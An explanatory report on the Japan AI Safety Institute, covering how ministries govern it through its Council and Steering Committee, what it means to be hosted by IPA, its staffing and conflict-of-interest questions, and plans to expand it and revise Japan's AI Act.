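# The Japan AI Safety Institute: how ministries govern it and what it means to be housed in IPA

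## What the institute is and how the ministries steer it

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that studies how to evaluate the safety of AI and publishes guides and testing tools for people who build and use AI. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the plan on 21 December 2023, seven weeks after Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, and the government set up the institute on 14 February 2024. It was the third of its kind, after the British and American ones. About 30 people work there, some of them part-time. The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher who is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The secretariat sits inside IPA, a public agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee.

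In its English slides of July 2026, J-AISI (2026) lists three roles for itself. It supports the government by investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drafting standards. It acts as a hub, collecting information on what Japanese companies and universities are doing and putting them in touch with one another. It also works with foreign institutes towards an international consensus. Six months earlier, J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026) gave the third role as joint work with Japanese research institutes and included foreign partners under the hub role. Slides that J-AISI (2024) published in December 2024 state that "J-AISI is not an R&D organization".

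### Who takes part

*National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI's annual report, defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy, security against attack and transparency, as well as physical, psychological and economic harm. Nearly every ministry is responsible for some part of this. The table shows whom each ministry sends to the Council, the senior of J-AISI's two governing meetings, and the ministry's main work in AI policy. The list of seats is from the Council's charter, the Cabinet Office (内閣府)'s *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), and much of the information on policy work is from slides the office prepared in March 2024.

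| Participant | Who sits on the Council | Main business in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Two heads of its science and innovation secretariat | Coordinates AI strategy and runs the Council |
| Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Head of the Commerce and Information Policy Bureau | Writes the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code for companies, with MIC; oversees IPA with the Digital Agency |
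| Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) | A senior telecoms official and the head of the Global Strategy Bureau | Co-writes the guidelines; works on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on AI rules that Japan began in 2023 |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) | Heads of the Foreign Policy and Economic Affairs Bureaus | Works on the Hiroshima AI Process with MIC |
| Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) | A senior official for cybersecurity and policy planning | Guidance on generative AI in schools; research policy |
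| Digital Agency | Head of the group for shared digital functions | Rules for ministries' own use of generative AI; oversees IPA with METI |
| National Security Secretariat, National Cybersecurity Office, National Police Agency, Ministry of Defense | Senior security and cyber officials | Cyberattacks, crime and national security |
| Ministries of health, agriculture and transport (since 2025) | Senior technical and policy officials | AI in the industries they supervise |

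In January 2026 J-AISI also drew up a chart of who does what. The ministries set the direction for the industries they supervise, and J-AISI gives technical advice. They share the lead on benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring an AI system, with the ministries handling policy and J-AISI handling the technical side. The ministries then lead the work of turning benchmarks into certification schemes, again with J-AISI advising. J-AISI is the sole lead only on misuse and malfunction, where it investigates and tests while the ministries play a smaller part.

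### Two tiers, and no chain of command

In this arrangement, coordination means that bodies with separate superiors, budgets and legal duties agree on what each will do. Command means that one body can give another an order that it must carry out. A coordinator can call a meeting, circulate a draft and ask for help, but it cannot overrule a ministry that refuses.

The Council sits at the top. It is a liaison body, and its full name translates roughly as the liaison meeting of ministries and agencies related to J-AISI. Under the charter of 29 February 2024, it had 19 members: 13 officials at or around the level of bureau director, the heads of five research and technical bodies, and J-AISI's own director. The Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat handles its administrative work.

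The Council's charter has five short articles. It lets the members "consider" (検討する) the government's policy on AI safety together, take in new members, and ask other officials or outsiders to attend. The members settle anything else about how the Council runs by agreement among themselves. The charter has no chair, voting rule, budget, or dispute procedure, and it gives the Council no power to instruct a member ministry. J-AISI's charts show an arrow running down from the Council with the label "government policy for AI safety assurance", and the annual report uses the word "directives". Both are fair descriptions of what reaches J-AISI, but the policy exists only once each member ministry has accepted it.

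Murakami chairs the Steering Committee, which is one level below the Council. According to J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), its members are the partner institutes and ministry officials at the level of division director, a rank or more below the officials on the Council. The committee discusses J-AISI's own plans and projects, and can create groups on particular themes. In March 2025 J-AISI started one for trying out safety evaluation in industry, and more than 30 organisations now take part in its four sub-groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

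The ministries agree on a general line in the Council. The Steering Committee works out what J-AISI should do about it, the secretariat in IPA does the work, and J-AISI reports its plans and results back to the Council. Nearly the same organisations sit on the Council and the Steering Committee. If a division director from MIC and one from METI disagree in the Steering Committee, the matter can go up to their bosses, who represent the same two ministries and also have to agree.

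In March 2024, the Cabinet Office planned for the Council to meet two or three times a year and the Steering Committee every month. The Council roughly kept to that schedule at first, meeting formally in February 2024, June 2024 and March 2025. The committee seems to have met less often than planned. J-AISI's December 2024 slides mention the committee's third meeting in connection with plans for the industry group, but on a monthly schedule that meeting would have taken place in the spring.

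### What the Council talked about

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, opened the first meeting, which lasted 35 minutes. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024), she told the ministries that J-AISI could not produce good results without their cooperation, and asked them to lend people as well as knowledge. Murakami then spoke about having seen AI as a researcher, as a developer and now as a user in an insurance company, and asked the ministries to take an active part. The minutes summarize everyone else's remarks in a single sentence, which says that those present spoke about their cooperation with J-AISI and their contributions to it.

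In June 2024 the members met online for an hour, joined by an outside expert, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo. The Cabinet Office presented the state of AI strategy, and J-AISI presented its early work, including a "crosswalk", an item-by-item comparison of the Japanese guidelines with the US government's AI risk framework. Murakami said that people who fear AI's risks too much may stop using it, and that this is also a risk, a point that recurs in Japanese AI policy. J-AISI also put forward a draft agreement with the partner institutes, which the Cabinet Office did not publish. The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2024) records that ministries and institutes stressed the importance of AI safety, had hopes for J-AISI and intended to cooperate with it.

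The March 2025 meeting was mostly J-AISI's account of its first full year, which covered its guide to evaluation, its guide to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), and meetings abroad. The Cabinet Office's summary, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025), notes only that the ministries spoke in response.

These minutes don't show whether the police wanted something that the economy ministry did not, or whether any ministry objected to anything. The only public clue to the ministries' interests is who attended. The police sent the head of their cyber bureau to all three meetings. The foreign ministry sent people from both its political and economic sides to the first two, but only from the economic side to the third. The health ministry, when it joined, sent the official responsible for the drug industry and medical data. These officials have different responsibilities,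 so it would be surprising if they had no differences. But the meetings lasted an hour or less and had more than 20 people in them, so officials probably worked out most of their differences beforehand.

March 2025 was also when the ministries of health, agriculture and transport first came to the Council. This is likely partly because J-AISI's industry group, which had healthcare as one of its subjects, started at the same time. The total has been twelve since then, but earlier official counts look inconsistent. The charter covers nine ministries and agencies if two Cabinet Secretariat offices, the National Security Secretariat and the national cybersecurity centre, are counted as one body. J-AISI's slides of late 2024 give ten because they count the two offices separately. The current figure counts the Cabinet Secretariat once, so the real growth was from nine to twelve. J-AISI's English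 slides of July 2026 use both methods. A chart of "12 ministries" shows the Cabinet Secretariat as one body, while the list on the next slide names its two offices separately and so has thirteen entries.

### The Headquarters above

Japan's AI Act, a 2025 law on promoting AI, created a much more senior body, the AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the other ministers. At its first meeting, on 12 September 2025, it set up an AI Strategy Promotion Council of senior officials from across the government, chaired by the minister for AI strategy, under the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025). In October the minister added a managers' meeting of division-level officials below that council. A Cabinet Office director-general chairs the managers' meeting and, under the rules in the Cabinet Office's *「人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会の開催について」の一部改正について（案）* (2025), decides alone how it runs.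 J-AISI's own Council looks weak by comparison, because its members have to agree on procedure.

Neither the Council's charter nor J-AISI's chart of July 2026 gives the Council a formal place in this hierarchy. The charter is more than a year older than the AI Act and cites no law. The two structures are connected through shared staff and members. The Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat serves both the Council and the managers' meeting, and all the Council's ministries also have seats in the newer bodies.

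In practice, discussion of J-AISI's future has moved from the Council to the Headquarters. After March 2025, the Council's members held informal meetings between May and July. On 19 December 2025, Takaichi, by then prime minister, instructed the ministers for AI strategy and for the economy at a session of the Headquarters to strengthen J-AISI drastically, with people from every ministry, industry and universities. Less than two years earlier, she had asked ministries for people as a favour at the Council. The change illustrates the difference between coordination and command, although the Cabinet Office still made requests to the ministries after the instruction.

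The managers' meeting discussed J-AISI on 22 January 2026. The agenda in the Cabinet Office's *第 2 回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) allowed 20 minutes for presentations and five for questions. Attendees included the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. The group discussed J-AISI again on 7 April, when the Cabinet Office presented a plan for strengthening the institute. The Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) summarizes that discussion in one line, as the January record did.

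The partner institutes have five seats on J-AISI's Council but none in the managers' meeting, and neither attendance list includes them. The Cabinet Office consulted them separately in March 2026, in hearings with four of the five, all except IPA, which hosts J-AISI.

### A hard case: the partner institutes

Coordination in this arrangement is most likely to work with the partner institutes. AIST (industrial technology), NICT (communications), NII (informatics) and RIKEN (basic science) employ many of Japan's researchers in this field, and they and IPA have belonged to the Council from the start. In August 2024 the four institutes made a partnership agreement with J-AISI. According to J-AISI, the parties do research and surveys together, the institutes give J-AISI advice and information, and J-AISI spreads the results and keeps everyone in contact. Institutes can register their own projects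 with J-AISI, which presents them together. The public description does not include any power for J-AISI to assign tasks to a partner.

The Cabinet Office's plan of April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, says that J-AISI lacks the resources and organisation for technical research, and so has not been able to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself. The plan adds that J-AISI does not check AI systems for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation of users' opinions. Japan's national research institutes have the expertise in AI safety, according to the plan, but J-AISI "has not been able to become their command centre" (司令塔, literally a control tower) and only uses what they produce.

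The Cabinet Office gives two examples. NII built data sets for making the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate, and J-AISI supplied the data sets to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically tests whether an AI system produces harmful content, then released that under its own name too. This tool seems to be the one J-AISI published as open-source software in September 2025. In its annual report, finished a week before the assessment came out, J-AISI writes simply that "we developed" the tool.

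The criticism is partly fair. J-AISI can organise joint work: in October 2025 it took the lead on a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, with sub-groups drawn from several organisations. By the end of its first half-year, the project had got as far as design principles and sample data. The criticism also judges J-AISI by a new standard. The institute began as a hub, said publicly in 2024 that it did not do research, and was never meant to command research institutes.

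The cause is more open to disagreement. The Cabinet Office blames a shortage of people and money. An earlier version of the same page, in the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* from January, used the shortage to explain only why J-AISI had confined itself to writing guides for companies. The April version presents it as the background to all the weaknesses. J-AISI also cites pay limits and a lack of specialists, but its annual report adds a structural cause that the Cabinet Office leaves out. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" of many bodies, each with its own rules for handling information, under a "multi-layered" system of governance that makes it hard to act quickly.

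J-AISI's explanation fits the case of the partners better. With more money, J-AISI could hire its own testers or buy more work like the work it bought from NEC, where a contract presumably let it specify what it wanted. It still could not tell NICT what to study. NICT answers to MIC, AIST answers to METI, and RIKEN and NII come under MEXT, and each has to justify its research programme to its own ministry. The shortage of staff is real and explains much of what J-AISI has not done in testing, but J-AISI lacks authority over its partners because it was never given any, not because it is short of staff.

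The comments that the Cabinet Office collected in its hearings and meetings that March suggest the same thing, although it does not say who made which. One was that J-AISI should become the centre of a stronger whole while each institute keeps its own varied research, in effect a request that J-AISI not direct the institutes. Another was a request for a standing forum where the partners could talk frankly, even though the institutes already had seats in two of J-AISI's governing meetings. Others were a concern that there was no place to discuss how Japan should position itself internationally, and advice to set priorities in view of J-AISI's limited resources.

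In April the Cabinet Office promised the forum and said it would map what the partners and others are already doing and have J-AISI look into whatever is missing. It may also revise the partnership agreement if necessary. These steps are all coordination, and J-AISI would have to fit its work around the institutes' programmes without any power to change them. The only proposal that goes beyond coordination is to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work alongside the ministries that oversee IPA, which would require a change in the law.

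## What it means to be housed in IPA

J-AISI is part of IPA, and the ministries that supervise IPA are set by law, so the Cabinet Office would need a new law to supervise J-AISI. As host, IPA employs J-AISI's staff, handles its accounts, provides its offices and signs its contracts in IPA's name. But the ministries agree in the Council on what J-AISI should work on, and IPA has only one seat there.

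Hosting also differs from ownership. A company can usually change a subsidiary's strategy, replace its managers or close it down. IPA did not found J-AISI on its own initiative, and it is hard to imagine IPA closing it against the prime minister's wishes. If the health ministry wanted a guide to testing medical AI, it would raise the idea in the Council or the Steering Committee, J-AISI would add the guide to its plans, and IPA would sign the contract with any outside firm that helped.

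### An institute without a law of its own

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency (独立行政法人). Japan introduced this kind of body in 2001 to move the delivery of public services out of the ministries, which would keep policy-making. Each agency is a legal person, so it can own property, employ people and go to court. Parliament sets each agency's tasks by statute, in IPA's case the 1970 Act on Facilitation of Information Processing.

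The ministry that supervises an agency is called its competent ministry, and a general law covering all such agencies sets out its main powers. The minister sets the agency's goals for three to five years, approves its plan for meeting them, and grades the results. The ministry pays the agency an operating grant. The minister appoints the agency's head and auditors, and the head picks the other executives. The minister does not give daily orders. The agency decides how to reach its goals, though the minister can demand a correction if it breaks the law or manages its work badly.

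All of this applies to IPA as a whole. METI can set AI safety goals for IPA, and IPA's head must then make sure J-AISI meets them.

J-AISI almost certainly has neither legal personality nor a founding statute. Three pieces of evidence support this inference. The government opened J-AISI eight weeks after announcing it, which left very little time for parliament to pass a law. The Cabinet Office's minutes of an expert meeting in April 2026 list Murakami under IPA's name as director of AISI. In *AI-IRS*, a talk on responding to AI incidents, Nimura (2026) gives two affiliations, one as chief researcher at J-AISI and the other with a systems group in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center.

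J-AISI can still act under its own name. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI developer Anthropic, which covers sharing evaluation methods and developing benchmarks. But a body without legal personality cannot owe money or sue for it, so IPA would presumably have to be the party to any contract that involves money.

### The rest of IPA

According to IPA, it began on 1 October 1970 as an association for building up a Japanese software industry. It commissioned programs, lent money to software developers and guaranteed their debts. In 1990 it became the designated body for receiving reports of computer viruses, and in 2004 it took its present legal form.

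Japanese people are most likely to encounter IPA through its national IT examinations, which range from a basic test for office workers to specialist papers for engineers. METI is responsible for the exam system and IPA runs the tests. About 740,000 people applied in fiscal 2024 and 250,000 passed, according to *情報処理技術者試験の見直しについて（検討案）* (2026), a leaflet on planned changes to the exams.

IPA's cybersecurity work is much closer to what J-AISI does. IPA keeps a public database of software vulnerabilities and has a rescue team that helps organisations under attack. It also runs schemes that certify or label the security of IT products and studies the security of AI systems.

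IPA's responsibilities grew quickly in 2025. The Digital Agency became its second competent ministry in April, according to IPA's slides on its management reforms, *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (2026). The Digital Agency is mainly interested in common data standards and systems that can exchange information. In August, IPA began offering finance to semiconductor and AI businesses by buying shares and guaranteeing debts, a role similar to the one it had in its early decades.

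In June 2026 IPA changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, keeping its initials. IPA says the old name dates from when its main job was to promote information technology, and that it now also works on AI, data, security and rule-making. The Japanese name, which contains the word for promotion (推進), did not change. The new English name does not affect IPA's legal duties or J-AISI's place within it.

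### What J-AISI gains and gives up

In the announcement of J-AISI's launch, which appears in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), METI explained its role by promising to use the knowledge and networks it had built up through IPA and AIST.

Speed was probably just as important. IPA already had a payroll, a procurement office, lawyers and a building. A separate agency would have needed its own statute, head, auditors and medium-term goals, which is a lot for about 30 people. IPA's management planning centre handles personnel, finance, legal affairs and publicity for the whole agency. J-AISI still does some administration itself. Three of the posts that the Cabinet Office asked ministries to fill in 2026 were for planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and internal rules.

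Security expertise may be the most useful thing IPA offers J-AISI. IPA's staff have spent years collecting reports of software flaws and judging whether products meet a standard, and they know a good deal that also applies to AI. Nimura's talk, for example, presents J-AISI's approach to AI incidents as an extension of methods cybersecurity teams already use. J-AISI might have taken the same approach in another agency, but in IPA the security experts were colleagues. The Cabinet Office also expects J-AISI to build its future testing facilities with partners such as IPA and NICT.

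In return, J-AISI has to fit into an organisation with many other jobs. In July 2025 IPA introduced executive officers responsible for particular fields, and AI is one of about ten such fields. IPA's board reviews which fields should get more money and staff and which existing projects to reconsider. Ideas for new policies start with the staff, go through the planning centre and the board, and then feed into work with METI on the following years' budget requests. No other ministry appears in IPA's slides at that stage.

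J-AISI's proposals probably take the same route, though this is not explicit in the slides. If so, its requests for resources have to persuade IPA's management and then METI, even though twelve ministries and agencies help decide what J-AISI should do. A project that mattered mainly to the police or the foreign ministry could have support in the Council and still rank low in IPA.

IPA also takes some of the credit for J-AISI's guides to evaluation and red teaming, which it lists among its own activities under the heading "AI Trust Framed by IPA". J-AISI has taken some credit for its partners' work in much the same way.

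Neither METI nor the Cabinet Office counts IPA among the causes of J-AISI's weaknesses. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) attributes them to fragile staffing and funding, as does the Cabinet Office's assessment that April. METI supervises IPA and might not want to criticise its own arrangement. The Cabinet Office was discussing whether to become a supervisor itself, so it had more reason to raise any problem with the host. Its silence is therefore better evidence that IPA is not the main obstacle.

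### Promoting, financing and testing under one roof

The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a public third party that checks the safety of AI from a neutral position. IPA, which houses J-AISI, promotes AI and can now own shares in companies that make it. The concern that these roles could create a conflict of interest is inferred from the roles themselves and doesn't rest on any known incident.

If IPA bought shares in a Japanese AI developer and J-AISI later tested that developer's model, a bad result could reduce the value of the shares. IPA's head would have final responsibility for both the investment and the test. METI is in a similar position one level up, because it wants the industry to grow and has a say in who leads IPA. Even if nobody ordered a finding changed, staff might choose a gentler test or take longer to publish. A foreign developer with a poor result could complain that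 the tester had a stake in a competitor, and the complaint would do damage even if the test had been fair.

IPA's management reforms make this conflict a little harder to deal with. They aim to turn separate centres into a single organisation that shares information and sets common priorities, which is sensible for most of what IPA does. But the usual protection against such a conflict is a barrier between the people who invest and the people who test, and the reforms are meant to remove barriers of that kind. IPA does have separate executive officers for finance and for AI, though both meet in the same executive committee.

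Still, a conflict of interest would have little effect at the moment, because J-AISI mainly publishes guides and tools and cannot keep a product off the market. IPA has also certified the security of IT products for years while promoting the industry that makes them. The two roles can support each other, because customers are more willing to buy a product when they trust its certificate, and a certificate that was too easy to get would soon be of no use to the industry.

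Moving J-AISI out of IPA wouldn't remove its aim of promoting AI. Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, describes J-AISI's purpose as having the information and technology needed to provide trustworthy AI, and making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Safety testing may serve this purpose, as Japanese policy holds, but the purpose still differs from finding out what is wrong with a model regardless of the consequences for the people selling it.

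The conflict of interest is mostly potential, but it will become more serious if the government's plans succeed. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to test the most advanced models for dangerous misuse and to give technical help to third-party certification schemes. IPA's shares in a developer will matter a great deal once a test result can delay that developer's launch or win it a customer. IPA could reduce the problem without moving J-AISI by publishing any stake it has in a developer whose model J-AISI tests, and by keeping its finance staff from seeing unpublished results.

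### A third supervisor

The idea of bringing in the Cabinet Office came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. In its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) of 19 December 2025, the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 set two goals for J-AISI. Developers around the world should commission it to evaluate their most advanced models before release, and it should become better at evaluating cybersecurity as AI changes both attack and defence. The subcommittee then made five requests to the government:

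- Use the British institute as the benchmark, and start by expanding J-AISI from 30 people to 60.
- Have every ministry lend staff to J-AISI, with several from each ministry that deals with digital policy.
- Let J-AISI hire experts itself, at salaries above those of civil servants.
- Make the Cabinet Office a joint competent ministry for J-AISI's work, with steady operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI.
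- Consider holding an AI summit in Japan soon.

The fourth request is the only one that would change J-AISI's legal position. The party argued that the Cabinet Office is the command centre for AI policy, and that J-AISI needs a firm financial base to employ full-time staff and carry out a larger programme. As a competent ministry, the Cabinet Office would presumably get a formal say in setting the part of IPA's goals that concerns J-AISI and in judging the results. It could also request money for J-AISI in its own budget instead of relying on METI to do so.

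The Digital Agency's arrival is a recent precedent for adding the Cabinet Office as a supervisor of IPA. But IPA would then have three supervisors that need to agree with one another, which would bring some of the slow coordination that J-AISI already deals with in the Council into the supervision of its host. The Cabinet Office would also gain no authority over the other partner institutes.

The Cabinet Office's plan of 7 April 2026 took up the request cautiously, calling for a study of joint supervision and stable funding, targeted for the end of spring. A slide in J-AISI's presentation of 1 July 2026 still names only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's competent ministries. This is weak evidence that supervision has not changed, because the slide is dated April 2025 and J-AISI may not have updated it.

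By then the discussion had widened to Japan's AI Act. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that the second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, provides for continual review of the legal framework, including the Act. A working group under the Cabinet Office began that review on 28 October. At its second meeting, on 11 November, it discussed J-AISI's role along with AI companies' duties and the state's powers, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

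A week later, the Cabinet Office's working group outlined five matters for the law to cover. Four concern companies' duties and the state's power to enforce them. The fifth is a larger role for J-AISI, though the outline does not specify how much larger. The news agency Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that a government panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November, and that the government wants to finish the bill and submit it to parliament early.

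Press accounts of the November outlines do not mention joint supervision, and the question looks unresolved. Adding J-AISI to the AI Act would give it a statutory basis, which it seems to have lacked so far, but would not by itself change who supervises IPA. Lawmakers could make both changes in one bill, or expand J-AISI's duties and leave IPA unchanged.

By November 2026 Toshiharu Furukawa was both digital minister and minister for AI strategy, so he was in charge of both the Cabinet Office's AI policy and one of IPA's two competent ministries. This link between the Cabinet Office and IPA might already achieve some of what the party wanted, but only until a reshuffle splits the two jobs.

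### The British and American hosts

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no agency between it and the ministry. It says its special structure lets it "operate like a startup". The Cabinet Office's comparison in April listed more than 200 staff and an initial budget of £100 million. Being close to a minister makes it easier for the institute to get money and attention, but also leaves it more exposed when policy changes. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

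The American centre is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Commerce Department and a host more like IPA. According to the Cabinet Office, the centre had about 30 people in 2024, roughly the size of J-AISI, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Being small and housed in a technical agency evidently does not rule out such work, although the American centre had the advantage of being in the same country as the leading developers.

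Being housed in a technical agency has not kept the US centre out of politics, however. Officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Critics fear that the centre might tone down its findings to please the technology industry. It had already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. It also had no permanent director. Supporters of the new arrangement say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

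The Liberal Democratic Party argued similarly for the Cabinet Office, saying that an evaluator nearer the centre of government would have the resources to do its job. The risk to independence is also similar. But the Japanese proposal would be more transparent, because parliament would have to pass a law and everyone could see who supervised J-AISI and for what. The American arrangement came to light through former officials who were afraid to give their names.

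## Whose staff and whose money

Few people work only for J-AISI. In December 2024, J-AISI described its secretariat as mainly people on loan from companies and ministries, plus some IPA staff. According to its December 2025 hiring guide, people who join the secretariat become IPA employees. These descriptions are compatible, because someone can formally be an IPA employee and still have a career and a boss elsewhere.

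### Four kinds of staff

Ordinary IPA employees have no other employer. IPA hires, pays and promotes them, and could presumably move them to its other work.

Officials seconded from a ministry work for J-AISI for a year or two and then return to the ministry, which normally decides their next post and promotion. A police official, for example, would have to return to the police even after helping to write a guide they disliked.

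People on secondment from companies work under a contract between the company and IPA. IPA pays the company at IPA's own rates, and the company presumably covers the difference if the person earns more. Most come full-time and spend one day a month back at the company to report on their work and learn what the company needs. Specialists can come for two or three days a week instead. The company gets a better-trained employee and early news of anything that isn't confidential. It can also propose work for J-AISI, which decides whether to do it.

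The Cabinet Office counted 31 people at J-AISI in April 2026, including some who also worked for IPA or RIKEN. Someone with a concurrent post keeps their main job, and that employer may need them on any day of the week. A company that lends someone full-time mostly has to wait until the secondment ends to get them back.

J-AISI has one clear rule about these outside ties. A company cannot bid for work that its own employee handles at J-AISI, but it can bid for everything else. This makes it harder for staff on loan to steer contracts to their employers. The rule doesn't cover their influence over guides and benchmarks, which could be worth more to a company than a contract. An engineer on loan from an AI developer could, without bad intent, suggest tests that the developer's models happen to pass.

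### A director with two employers

Akiko Murakami joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She kept that job when she became J-AISI's first director in February 2024 (Murakami, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, slides, October 2024). Her duties at the insurer have grown since then. J-AISI's slides of July 2026 list her as Sompo Japan's chief data officer and, since 2025, also as a managing executive officer and group chief data officer at its parent company.

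Sompo can expect Murakami to look after its data strategy and interests, and J-AISI can expect her to put the public first. These duties will usually have little to do with each other, but they could overlap in finance. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to develop benchmarks for that industry, among others, and insurers could be among the companies that use them. The bidding rule is also hard to apply to a director. Read strictly, it would bar Sompo from every J-AISI contract, because Murakami is responsible for all of them. But the hiring guide restricts only projects in which a person is directly involved, and it is unclear how many that covers for a director.

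There is no known case of Murakami favouring Sompo, and an insurer is a fairly safe second employer. A senior executive at an AI developer would have a much worse conflict, because J-AISI may test that developer's models. A full-time director would have more time for J-AISI, but the government might have struggled to find someone with her experience at a public salary. Her role is at least clear in formal meetings. In the April 2026 minutes, the Cabinet Office listed her under IPA and the other business members under their companies.

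### From five teams to three groups

*AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a slide deck J-AISI produced in its first months, shows five teams inside IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center: strategy and planning, technology, frameworks, standards, and security. The centre's head, Kenji Hiramoto, was also J-AISI's secretary general and one of its two deputy directors. He had advised METI and run data strategy at the Digital Agency, the two bodies that now supervise IPA. The other deputy, Hideyuki Teraoka, was a career MIC official who came from the national cybersecurity centre.

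By December 2025 another former MIC official, Nishimura, had replaced Teraoka and was the only one of the three top executives working at J-AISI full-time. By July 2026 Nishimura had also become secretary general, Hiramoto remained a deputy, and J-AISI had added a third deputy, Sekine, and a senior official for strategy and governance, Asaoka. Two deputies in a row have come from MIC, so the ministry may have a regular claim on the post, which would give it a voice inside an agency it does not supervise.

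J-AISI's hiring guide lists seven teams, including new ones for the use of AI in industry and for international work. Its annual report, three months later, lists six and has no separate international team. With 20 full-time staff, J-AISI had only about three for each of the seven teams. By July 2026 it had merged the teams into three groups, for strategic planning, evaluation research and safety verification. Two of the three names refer to testing, which fits the government's wish for J-AISI to evaluate AI systems itself. Larger groups should also cope better when someone on secondment leaves.

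### About 30 people, and targets of 60, 100 and 200

J-AISI's hiring guide gives a total of 35 staff in December 2025. Its annual report gives about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers. The latest count, from the Cabinet Office, is 31 in April 2026, unchanged from January. These figures don't show growth, and they probably differ because the documents treat part-time and concurrent posts differently.

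The staffing targets have grown much faster. In December 2025 the draft of the first AI Basic Plan called for the government to double J-AISI's staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Doubling meant about 60 people, the number the ruling party also wanted. Prime Minister Takaichi's instruction of 19 December set a target of 200, on a par with Britain.

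The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 sets lower targets for J-AISI of 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. Even if J-AISI meets them, it could still have only half the staff Takaichi wanted more than three years after her request. In July 2026 she again promised to strengthen J-AISI's functions and organisation, but the remarks published by the prime minister's office contain no number.

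### Thirteen people from the ministries

In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend people to J-AISI. It had 13 posts in mind, though it was still adjusting the number in April:

- Three to run the organisation, including its dealings with ministries and companies.
- One to work with foreign institutes.
- Five to write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, and to work on data quality and certification.
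- Three for AI security and national security.
- One to survey how people use AI, including improper development and use.

The Cabinet Office expected assistant directors or section chiefs, who are junior to mid-ranking officials, but would accept anyone able to do the work. It wanted them to arrive between April and July 2026 and stay for one to two years.

It is not publicly known which ministries sent people. The Cabinet Office said only that some had come to discuss it early, after the ruling party called on every ministry to take part. MIC's contribution is the easiest to see, because of the two deputy directors.

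Thirteen more people would bring J-AISI to about 44. None of the posts is explicitly for building or running tests of AI models, so J-AISI would have to hire most of its testers or borrow them from companies and research institutes. The Cabinet Office says J-AISI is already recruiting AI engineers, mainly researchers.

Borrowed officials can still be very useful. Someone on loan from the health ministry can call the right person there and find out what the ministry would accept. Since J-AISI cannot give ministries orders, much of its influence on them probably depends on such contacts. The ministries also benefit, because their officials return knowing more about AI safety. The ruling party cited the need to train such experts as a reason for its request.

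The main drawback is that these staff stay only temporarily. An official who came in July 2026 for two years would leave before the end of fiscal 2028, the deadline for reaching 100 people. Much of the skill in evaluating AI comes from practice, so a successor would have to learn it on the job. J-AISI is open about this turnover and describes itself in its hiring guide as a hub that leads to the next stage of a career.

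Divided loyalty will become more serious if J-AISI starts testing unreleased models, since some of the testers could go back to rival developers. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to help protect sensitive information. Clearances can limit who sees that information, but testers who return to their old employers will still remember what they saw.

The pay limits that J-AISI cites in its annual report make it hard to replace borrowed staff with permanent ones. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office planned for METI and IPA to adjust IPA's pay system so that J-AISI could offer higher and more flexible salaries. The pay problem comes partly from J-AISI being housed in IPA, and it looks much easier to fix than J-AISI's lack of authority over its partners.

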